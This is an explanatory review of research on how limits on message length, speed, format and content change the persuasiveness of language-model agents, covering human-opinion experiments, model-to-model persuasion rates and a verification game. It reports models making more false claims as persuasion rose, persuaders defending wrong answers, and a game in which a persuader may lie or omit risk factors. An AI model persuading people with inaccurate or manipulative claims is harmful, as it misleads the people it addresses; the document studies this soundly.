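# Persuasion by language-model agents under limits on message length, format and content

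## What it means to limit how an agent may argue, and how the effect is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to what it receives. An agent is such a model working toward a goal with little supervision from step to step, sometimes using tools such as a search engine. People now give agents the task of persuasion, in which the agent tries, by argument, to change what a person (such as a voter, donor or shopper) or another agent believes or chooses. Whoever sets the task can also restrict how the agent argues, for example by limiting the number of words, forbidding false statements or allowing only answers from a list. Researchers have begun to test how such restrictions affect persuasion.

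When agents handle a medical insurance claim, the patient's agent is the persuader, called the sender in game theory papers, and the insurer's agent is the receiver. The persuader has seen the whole medical file and writes the submission. The receiver reads it, looks up the few details its budget allows, and estimates how strong the claim really is. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) turns this case into a game for pairs of models, in which the persuader may, for instance, report a favorable lab test and leave out the risk factors. If the insurer sent a second agent to argue against the claim, a third agent could act as a judge, which is a receiver that hears two opposed persuaders and picks a side.

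### The kinds of constraint

A constraint is any limit on how a persuader may argue. The simplest is a limit on length. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, set caps of 30 to 300 words on the arguments a judge would read.

Limits on speed and on the number of turns apply to conversations. In one condition of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the model wait about 92 seconds before each reply, the pace of the expert debaters it competed against. All their conversations lasted between 2 and 10 turns, a turn being one message and the reply to it. Message length and reply time together determine the persuader's throughput, the rate at which it delivers text. The tightest limit on turns is a single message with no conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational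 AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some participants one 200-word message to read, with no chance to reply.

A constraint on format or vocabulary limits the form a message can take. In the insurance game, the persuader sends structured claims, each naming one attribute of the case, such as the completeness of the clinical documentation, and giving it a value from 0 to 4. It may add a short statement in free text (ordinary language with no fixed form). Whether a claim can be checked is a separate matter that depends on what the receiver can do with it. The insurer's agent has a tool that looks up the values of half the attributes, sometimes unreliably, but has no tool for the rest.

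Rules on content require or forbid certain material. In the insurance game, the free statement may not introduce new numbers or contradict the structured claims, and Agarwal and Khanna forbade one of their persuaders to express any doubt. A truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims, is also a rule on content. The last kind of limit concerns the medium, since a campaign may deliver the same script as a text message, a phone call or a video.

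### Outcomes when the receiver is a person

Studies with people usually ask each participant to rate agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. A control group goes through the same procedure without the persuasion. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, in percentage points:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

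In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, each rating was the mean of three items, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the comparison for each participant's starting opinion, the issue, how many such conversations the participant had already had, and differences among individual persuaders and among individual participants.

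An invented example shows why a control group is needed. Four people talk to a persuader and afterwards give ratings of 62, 48, 71 and 55, an average of 59. Four others, the control group, talk about gardening and give ratings of 50, 44, 58 and 52, an average of 51. Both groups started at an average of 50. The first group rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 1 without hearing an argument, so the persuasive effect is 8 points. This is an average, so it could come from everyone moving a little or one person moving a lot.

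Reports often also give the relative gain, which is easy to confuse with the difference in points. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, which they also expressed as 41% more persuasive. Both figures are correct, but the percentage sounds larger because the message alone moved people by only about 7 points.

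### Outcomes when the receiver is a model

Models give answers that a program can sort into categories, so these studies count switches. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, set out the standard rates. The receiver first answers a question alone and gives answer $y_B$. It then reads a message arguing for a different answer, $y_A$, and answers again, giving $\hat{y}$. Take a set $S$ of $n$ such cases, and let $n_A$ be the number in which the second answer is $y_A$ and $n_B$ the number in which it is still $y_B$. Then

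$$PR = \frac{n_A}{n}, \qquad RR = \frac{n_B}{n}, \qquad OR = \frac{n - n_A - n_B}{n}$$

The persuasion rate (PR) is the share of cases in which the receiver moves to the answer the persuader argued for. The remain rate (RR) is the share in which the receiver keeps its own answer. The other rate (OR) covers all other cases, including refusals and replies with no valid answer.

The choice of questions in $S$ matters as much as the formula. For factual questions, Zhao and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, and kept only the questions that the receiver had first answered correctly. The persuader always argued for a wrong option. Suppose the receiver gets 150 of 200 questions right. After reading the messages, it switches to the advocated wrong answer on 60 of the 150, keeps its answer on 78, and does something else on 12. The persuasion rate is 40%, the remain rate 52% and the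 other rate 8%. Dividing the same 60 switches by all 200 questions would give a persuasion rate of 30%. A high rate on these factual questions is bad, because it means the receiver often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

For matters of opinion, which have no correct answer, the categories are support, neutral and oppose. Zhao and colleagues counted one step, such as from oppose to neutral, as full success. Because three categories can miss small changes, they added a measure called normalized change, for which the receiver scores its support from 1 to 5. The measure divides each move by the distance available in that direction and counts moves away from the target as negative. If the target is 5, a receiver that moves from 2 to 3 scores (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or about 0.33, while one that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1. Moves of equal size can therefore get very different scores, which matters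 when a study reports only the average.

A judge calls for a different count, since it hears both sides. Agarwal and Khanna had one model explain a correct answer and another defend a false one, and took as their basic measure the share of $N$ questions on which the judge picked the false side. They also weighted the errors by the judge's confidence $c_i$:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{\text{judge picks the false side}\}, \qquad \text{weighted rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\{\text{judge picks the false side}\}\, c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

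The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The confidence figure is the judge's own rating of its certainty multiplied by the probability that the model internally assigned to its choice. If a judge gets one question in four wrong with confidence 0.9, and the other three right with confidence 0.5 each, the plain rate is 25% and the weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. A judge that guessed at random would have a plain rate of 50%, so 25% is a weak result for the false side, though it can look strong next to a persuasion rate.

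### Payoffs in games

Game studies score both players. In the insurance game the private facts form a list $\theta$, and the receiver, after reading the message $m$ and checking what it wishes to check, produces an estimate $\hat{\theta}$. Mahmud and colleagues define the payoffs as

$$U_{\text{receiver}} = -\,\ell(\theta, \hat{\theta}) - \lambda \cdot \text{cost of checks}, \qquad U_{\text{persuader}} = g(\hat{\theta}, \theta) - \gamma \cdot \text{cost of claims}$$

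The receiver's payoff falls when it is wrong (the loss $\ell$) and when it uses checks, which carry a cost. The persuader gains through $g$, which rewards an accurate estimate on some attributes and a high estimate on others, and each claim it makes has a cost. The parameters $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of these costs. On an attribute where $g$ rewards only a high estimate, a true value of 2 on the scale from 0 to 4 earns the persuader 0.5 if the receiver believes it, and a successful lie of 4 earns 1. If a fully reliable check exposes the lie, the persuader's whole reward for persuasion in that round falls to zero, and the cost of its claims is still deducted. The payoff therefore depends on luck and on how many claims the persuader makes, as well as on persuasion, so a persuader can raise its score just by making fewer claims.

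### Why the scales do not convert

An effect of 8 points can't be converted into a persuasion rate such as 40%. The effect is the average change on a scale, minus the change in a control group. The persuasion rate is the share of cases that passed a threshold, with no adjustment for a control group, so a model that changes its answer whenever it is asked again can be counted as persuaded. The factual tests also start only from correct answers, while the human studies include people regardless of their initial opinion.

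The same conversations give very different figures on the two scales. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, the AI without limits had an average effect of 13.9 points, and 48% of the people who initially opposed the stance it argued for ended up supporting it. Converting either figure into the other would require knowing how far from the midpoint each person started. Persuasion rates are also hard to compare between model studies. Zhao and colleagues fixed the right answer at option A and the advocated one at option D. When they reversed the positions, the absolute rates changed, although the pattern across models held. The safe comparison is between conditions with and without the limit in the same experiment.

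### Whether the model kept to the limit

That comparison assumes the limit took effect. A program can enforce a delay or a maximum number of turns, but a word limit is usually just a sentence in the model's instructions, and models follow it loosely. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics under several word caps. Under a cap of 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3 wrote 190 on average and Grok 4 wrote 107. Under a cap of 1,000, the averages ranged from 280 to 881, and every model wrote more than it did with no cap. Their study was not about persuasion, but it suggests that in a persuasion study, one model's messages may be nearly twice as long as another's under the same word limit.

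How closely models follow a length limit depends on the instruction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, measure the error as length deviation, the difference between actual and requested length divided by the requested length. By that formula, the outputs described above were 46% short for Grok 4 and 5% short for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 26 models and requests from 16 to 8,192 words, they found "at most" instructions far easier to satisfy than exact targets. GPT-4o scored 97 out of 100 on "at most" instructions and 49 on exact targets, though a text of half the permitted length also satisfies "at most". Newer models still miss exact targets. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked three of them for passages of 300 or 600 words and got average errors of 7 to 12%, even with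 a second attempt when the first fell outside the accepted range. Part of the cause seems to be that models lose track of how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports tests on three small models in which a model's estimate of its output length got worse as the text grew. Hackenburg and colleagues had to reset the requested length every day to make the average length match that of human debaters.

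If some models follow a length limit more closely than others, the results can be mistaken for a difference in persuasive skill. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) tested models on rewriting texts to be more persuasive at a similar length. GPT-4 kept to the length most closely, and its rewrites sounded more persuasive when the restriction was removed. Ranking the models under the restriction would therefore have penalized GPT-4 for following the instruction.

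Compliance also includes whether the model argues or answers at all when instructed to. Zhao and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini out of their main comparison on opinions because it refused so many of the questions. Counting refusals as failures makes a limit look stronger than it is, while dropping them changes the set of questions being compared.

### Whether the limit changed only one thing

The other difficulty is that changing one feature of a text tends to change others. Zhou and colleagues note that shortening a passage can remove facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message length and speed, the number of fact-checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If the model was less persuasive under that limit, the difference could come from the shorter messages, the slower replies or the missing claims. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found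 that every model covered fewer of the standard points on a topic as the word limit fell. The shorter messages were also more concentrated, with each point they included taking up 12 to 20% of the text at 50 words, compared with 4 to 6% at 1,000.

Changing an argument's style can also change its length. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, note that it is hard to write texts that differ only in persuasiveness, and cite earlier work in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths. In their experiment, the average lengths were fairly close, but the most persuasive version used exaggerated and manipulative language, so it differed in more than persuasiveness. The best remedy is to hold one feature fixed while changing another, for example by padding a short argument with filler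 until it is as long as the one it is compared with. Few studies do this, and much of the disagreement about limits comes from results with more than one plausible explanation.

### Four views of what limits do

One view is that limits weaken persuasion because they reduce how much information a persuader can deliver. Another is that length itself sways receivers, especially when they are models, whatever the extra words contain. A third is that a few fixed signals are enough to influence a receiver, so a persuader loses little by giving up free text. A fourth is that persuasion depends most on whether the receiver can check the claims.

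## The view that length and speed limits weaken persuasion by cutting information

The first of these views starts from the ability of language models to produce relevant facts, or statements that look like facts, on almost any subject within seconds, which no person can match. If people change their minds largely because they hear reasons that are new to them, then limits on length or speed make a model less persuasive by reducing the number of claims it can present. The best evidence for this comes from two sets of experiments on people, run by overlapping research teams. Zhao and colleagues found that longer messages also raised the persuasion rate when the receiver was a model, but a model may be responding to length itself.

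### Facts as the most effective strategy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the larger set of experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The 19 models tested argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for storytelling, appeals to the participant's own moral values, signs that other people agreed, the style of a parliamentary debate, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Another described all the techniques and let the model choose. The last, called the information prompt, asked for a lot of facts and evidence.

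The information prompt moved people the most, by 10.6 points on average, which was 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. The next best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added only 0.4 points. Models trained with ten times the computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive.

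To see whether facts explained these differences, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader made in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with an average correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The 0.30 estimate is fairly precise (0.23 to 0.38), but the correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, as expected when each comparison rests on eight instructions.

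Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use. Another result from the same experiments suggests that other factors also matter. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best, and let it choose the reply at each turn. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that gain, so the selected replies must also have been better in ways unrelated to the number of claims.

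The models also made more false claims when they made more claims overall. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50. The share of accurate claims was lower where persuasion was higher. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in two experiments, from 70% to 56% and from 82% to 72%. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

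The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The simplest explanation is that a model producing more facts runs out of good ones and makes more errors. If so, a limit on length might remove false claims as well as true ones, though none of the 2025 conversations had such a limit.

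### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues did impose a limit in their 2026 experiments. They mainly wanted to test whether AI could beat people who persuade professionally or competitively, and they used the limit to investigate why it won. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, typically lasting 6 turns and 14 minutes. Three of the experiments concerned opinions on ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used the information strategy that had done best in 2025.

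The human persuaders came in five classes:

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited online, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
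| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who returned for about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policy positions everyone would argue. They also received a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI, on top of prizes of up to £1,000. Despite these advantages, none of the 318 estimates of individual ability, which count returning debaters twice, was above the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, about 4 points below that average. Among people who began by opposing the position, the human classes won over 24% to 34%, compared with 48% for the AI.

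Coaching did not make the debaters much more persuasive. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote about 10 more words per message (19%) and made 1.6 more claims per conversation (54%). Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the gain may be due to chance.

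The chat platform also limited the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. The researchers acknowledge that the pasting ban may have slowed people who would otherwise have used prepared answers. The platform's restrictions could therefore explain some of the AI's lead.

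### Slowing the AI to human speed

Without limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The debaters had written a little over 50 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply. In the second experiment, the researchers added a constrained AI that aimed for the debaters' average length and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. Its messages were about 55 words long. Conversations had nearly the same number of turns with the limits (6.4) as without them (6.5), so the constrained AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the unconstrained AI about 1,900.

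The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In a direct comparison of the two versions of the AI, the limited version was 4.2 points less persuasive (2.8 to 5.5). This is the strongest result for the view, because the researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random and the models had the same goal in both.

The limit removed more than four fifths of the AI's words but only about 30% of its persuasive effect, which was 13.9 points without constraints. Even when held to short, slow messages, the AI was as persuasive as debaters who had trained for years and then practiced against it. This suggests that capping messages at 50 words would not make an AI persuader harmless.

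### The length-matching formula

Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers gave up on controlling each message and controlled the average instead. Every day they gave each model a new target, calculated from what it had written so far:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the target average length, $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample collected by day $t$, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average message length up to that day, and $\ell_t$ is the length to request next.

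Suppose the goal is 51 words, and with 40% of the sample collected a model has averaged 60. Then

$$\ell_t = \frac{51 - 0.4 \times 60}{1 - 0.4} = \frac{27}{0.6} = 45$$

If the model writes 45 words a message for the remaining 60% of the sample, the overall average will be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. A model that had averaged only 42 words would get a target of 57.

The correction always comes after the fact, and the later it comes, the larger it has to be. If the same model were still averaging 60 words with 80% of the sample collected, the next target would be 15 words, which is hardly enough for an argument. The method also makes two groups comparable only on average. In the example, people who took part early met a wordier persuader than people who took part late, and perhaps no one met one that wrote exactly 51 words. This matters little for the researchers' comparison of averages, but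 it would matter to anyone who wanted to know how persuasion changes at a particular length.

### Signs that the limit worked by removing information

The limit reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. To find out why, the researchers looked at how participants rated their conversation partner. Ratings of how strong the partner's arguments were and how much the participant had learned fell most, each by about 11.8 points. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while the partner seemed more human by 7.5 points. If the limit had mainly made the AI seem cold or awkward, one would expect ratings of warmth to have fallen most, but they fell less than ratings of argument strength and learning.

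The fall in claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 also supports this view. The researchers compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 human and AI conditions. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation between conditions ($R^2 = 0.89$). The relationship was about as strong among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that long messages simply impressed people. The number of accurate claims alone was a weaker predictor ($R^2 = 0.75$), which may be because participants gave credit to false claims as well as true ones.

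On the logarithmic scale, doubling the number of claims has the same effect whether a persuader goes from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, so each further claim adds less than the one before. The effect of the limit fits this pattern better than it fits a constant gain per claim. At the 0.30 points per claim found in 2025, losing 25 claims would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the actual reduction was 4.2.

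The number of claims could also explain why AI persuaded better than people did. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it and left out the constrained AI, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who made as many claims as an AI would therefore be expected to persuade about as well, though no human class came close to making that many. The AI's advantage was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points against 5.4), which is consistent with the AI being more persuasive because it tells people things they don't know.

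### Where the inference is weak

The limit changed length and speed together, and no condition had short messages that arrived at once or long ones that arrived after a wait. At 92 seconds for each of 6.4 turns, participants spent about 10 minutes of a constrained conversation waiting. People who wait may lose interest, do something else in another window or forget the last point, and any of these could weaken persuasion even if message length had no effect. The ratings make waiting less likely to be the main cause but don't rule it out, since a distracted participant would probably also report learning less. The result therefore applies to throughput, and the 4.2 points can't be divided between length and delay.

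The link between claims and persuasion is also correlational. The researchers assigned people to persuaders but did not directly set the number of claims each persuader made. A persuader that makes more claims usually also explains more, answers more objections and seems better informed. Thirteen averages can correlate closely with the number of claims even when the real cause is something else that rises with it.

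One comparison in the 2026 data is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made about 3 before coaching and about 4.6 after it. The constrained AI made about 12, yet it wrote at nearly the same speed as the coached debaters and was equally persuasive. The difference in total text was much smaller, at roughly 290 words per conversation for the debaters and 350 for the AI. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or used more of their words to show why a claim mattered, as competitive debating teaches. Either explanation would mean that better arguments can make up for fewer claims, and that the near-perfect line across 13 conditions hides some differences in skill. The adjusted comparison between people and machines may point the same way, since including the constrained AI shifted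 it to 1.4 points in favor of the humans, though this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Every model in the opinion experiments had instructions to argue from information, the strategy that a word limit should hurt most. A persuader that relied on a single vivid story or a well-chosen question might lose much less at 50 words. Judging by the 2025 results, it would also be less persuasive without a limit. A limit could therefore narrow the differences between strategies without changing which is best, but the experiments did not test this.

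An experiment that shortened the messages without changing the speed challenges this view more directly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people in the US to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it. With no length limit, the AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation and belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. For another group, the AI was told to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive." It wrote 588 words and made about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), and belief fell by 13.8 points.

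The shorter version therefore did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. After adjustment for people's initial belief, it was 2.7 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points behind to 6.9 ahead. Costello and colleagues point out that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the whole effect. But the interval excludes the loss expected from cutting claims. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have put the shorter version about 2.6 points behind. The comparison is rough, because the 0.30 comes from political opinions in the UK and the two teams counted claims by different methods. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that every lost claim reduces persuasion.

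The two findings can both be true. The AI in the conspiracy study wrote three messages per conversation, so even the short version averaged nearly 200 words a message, more than three times the length of the constrained AI's. Costello and colleagues found that the model, when told to be brief, cut back sharply on building rapport but only slightly on factual rebuttal. A mild limit may therefore remove mostly padding, while a severe one forces the model to cut its arguments. That would fit a logarithmic relationship, in which the last few claims in a long message add little to its persuasiveness. It is equally possible that the delay caused much of the loss in persuasion in the 2026 experiments, since participants in the conspiracy study did not have to wait.

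The conspiracy study gives the broader account better support. In another condition, the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Because assignment was random, this is causal evidence that persuasion depends on content, not just a correlation. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the result doesn't show which of them people needed. It does suggest that the kind of content a limit removes matters more than the amount.

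### Donations, and what was left months later

The last of the 2026 experiments measured behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. People who had talked to the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

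The AI had no limit on length or speed in this experiment, so the results don't show how a limit would change its effect. The reasons for its success are also less clear than they were for opinions. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. Its lead was largest on helping people form a definite plan to give (15 points), followed by getting them to commit step by step (12.6), and was smaller on information about impact (10.3). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action. A word limit that reduces an AI's effect on opinions by a third could therefore reduce its effect on donations by more or less than that.

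Most of these effects were short-lived. The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the others. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the main results. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had remained after one month.

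All these figures come from paid study participants who had agreed to give a conversation their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares that setting with something closer to ordinary use. In a survey, one open conversation about universal basic income moved people 0.36 standard deviations toward the side they had not favored, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion on the same subject had little effect. One explanation the researchers consider is that participants rarely came across a persuasive conversation. In daily life, the number of claims an AI can fit into a message may therefore matter less than whether the subject comes up.

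## The view that length itself sways model receivers

In the experiments with people, the number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Models may respond differently, perhaps because training has led them to associate length with quality. If they have a length bias, meaning they find longer messages more convincing regardless of content, then a word limit weakens the persuader partly through the loss of length itself.

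To test whether length itself sways a model, researchers have to make a message longer without adding content. This is awkward with people, who would notice a page of nonsense, but easy with models. Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test.

### Longer messages and shared reasoning

The experiments used seven models, among them o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller ones. Five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and three of those also ran with reasoning switched off. Each of these ten versions tried to persuade the others on factual questions from MMLU and on 1,000 debatable claims. The persuader wrote one message, and the receiver replied with a single letter. On the factual questions, the persuader was told to assume that the wrong answer was true and explain why it made sense.

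The receiver mattered more than the persuader. Weaker receivers were persuaded more often, while stronger persuaders did only slightly better than weak ones. Models also changed their answers more readily on questions of opinion than on questions of fact.

The researchers then varied the maximum length of the message, counted in tokens (units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). As the limit rose, messages grew longer, the persuasion rate generally went up and fewer receivers kept their original answer. This pattern was clearest on factual questions. Some increases in length brought no gain. The effect of length can't be separated from that of content here, because a longer message usually gives more reasons. A tight limit may also cut a message off before it has made its point.

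Sharing the persuader's reasoning also had a large effect. When a reasoning model included the working that led to its message, rather than sending only the finished message, its persuasion rate on factual questions rose by 21 percentage points on average.

### Replacing the reasoning with filler

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text but kept the finished message, which argued for the wrong answer. They used one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver. Both are small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

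| Text sent along with the message | Same length as the reasoning? | Persuasion rate (%) | Change from message alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 46.3 | 0 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | Yes | 65.8 | +19.5 |
| Padding | Yes | 62.3 | +16.0 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 61.6 | +15.3 |
| The conclusion, repeated | Yes | 70.9 | +24.6 |
| Another model's reasoning | Not matched | 32.4 | −13.9 |

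The 19.5-point gain from the persuader's own reasoning combines the effects of its arguments, its length and its further mentions of the answer. To isolate length, the researchers replaced the reasoning with padding, a blank symbol that programs use to fill out short texts, and matched the number of tokens exactly for each message. Padding alone produced 82% of the gain, which leaves only 3.5 points for the meaning of the reasoning. A model might treat the blank symbol in some special way, but random tokens gave almost the same result.

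Repeating the conclusion brings back the answer but none of the reasons for it. Repetition worked better than the real reasoning by 5.1 points.

The last row shows that content still matters. The substitute text was Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about the same question, and adding it made the message less persuasive than adding nothing. If only length counted, any added text should have helped. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Another possible explanation is that Gemini, a stronger model, noted the correct answer while preparing to argue for the wrong one, which would have given the receiver an argument against the message.

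### Length and the stated conclusion

In a further set of tests, the researchers gave the filler fixed lengths. The persuasion rates, in percent, were:

| Filler | 20 tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Random tokens | 54.7 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

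The padding row is the best evidence for this view. The padding is meaningless at every length, yet the rate rises by about 21 points between 20 and 1,000 tokens, so length itself made messages more persuasive to this receiver.

The other rows show that length was not the only cue. Neither random tokens nor padding carries any meaning, yet 20 random tokens raised the rate by 8.4 points over the message alone, while 20 padding tokens raised it by 0.7. Twenty tokens of the conclusion, roughly one sentence, raised it by 16 points, as much as padding the length of the full reasoning (362 tokens on average).

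The researchers also held the total at 362 tokens and varied how often the conclusion appeared in the padding, from once to ten times, and whether it came at the start, middle or end. Every combination gave a persuasion rate between 72.4% and 74.9%. It helped to state the conclusion once more, separately from the main message, but further copies made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as an effect of repetition.

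The message alone persuaded in 46.3% of cases. Adding either a short conclusion or 362 tokens of padding raised this to 62.3%. Adding both raised it to about 73%, a gain of 27 points, which is slightly less than the 32 points the two effects sum to. Length and a clear statement of the answer therefore seem to work largely separately. A word limit would remove only the effect of length, because a persuader can state its conclusion in a dozen words.

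The correct answer was always option A and the advocated one always option D, so the nonsense filler might have pushed a small model toward the last option for reasons unrelated to the argument. Reversing the positions left the ranking of models intact, but that check did not cover the filler. The experiment also lacked a condition with filler and no argument, which would have helped.

### Filler without an argument

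An experiment with pictures comes close to including that condition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, used 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs and 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text. They kept only questions that every model had answered correctly, then gave each model text arguing for a wrong option, in up to four rounds.

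Two of the models also received neutral text, which was as long as the persuasive text but favored no option. After one round of neutral text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 97.8% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 99.2%. After one round of persuasive text, the figures were 64.4% and 69.9%. Even after four rounds of neutral text, both models stayed above 95%.

This seems to contradict the padding result, but the two experiments tested different things. The neutral text replaced an argument, while Zhao and colleagues added filler to one. It is quite possible that filler has no effect by itself but still makes an argument more convincing. The picture experiment also removes some of the doubt about the padding result, since it suggests that meaningless text does not usually make a model abandon a correct answer.

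Another condition in the same experiment is harder to reconcile with length bias. The models read one persuasive paragraph in the first round and only neutral text in the next three. Over those three rounds, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.4 for GPT-4o, about as much as with neutral text throughout (2.6 and 2.2), so adding filler after the argument did not strengthen it. The difference may be that this filler arrived in separate messages, after the models had already answered once. The models could also check the argument against the photograph, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had only its own knowledge.

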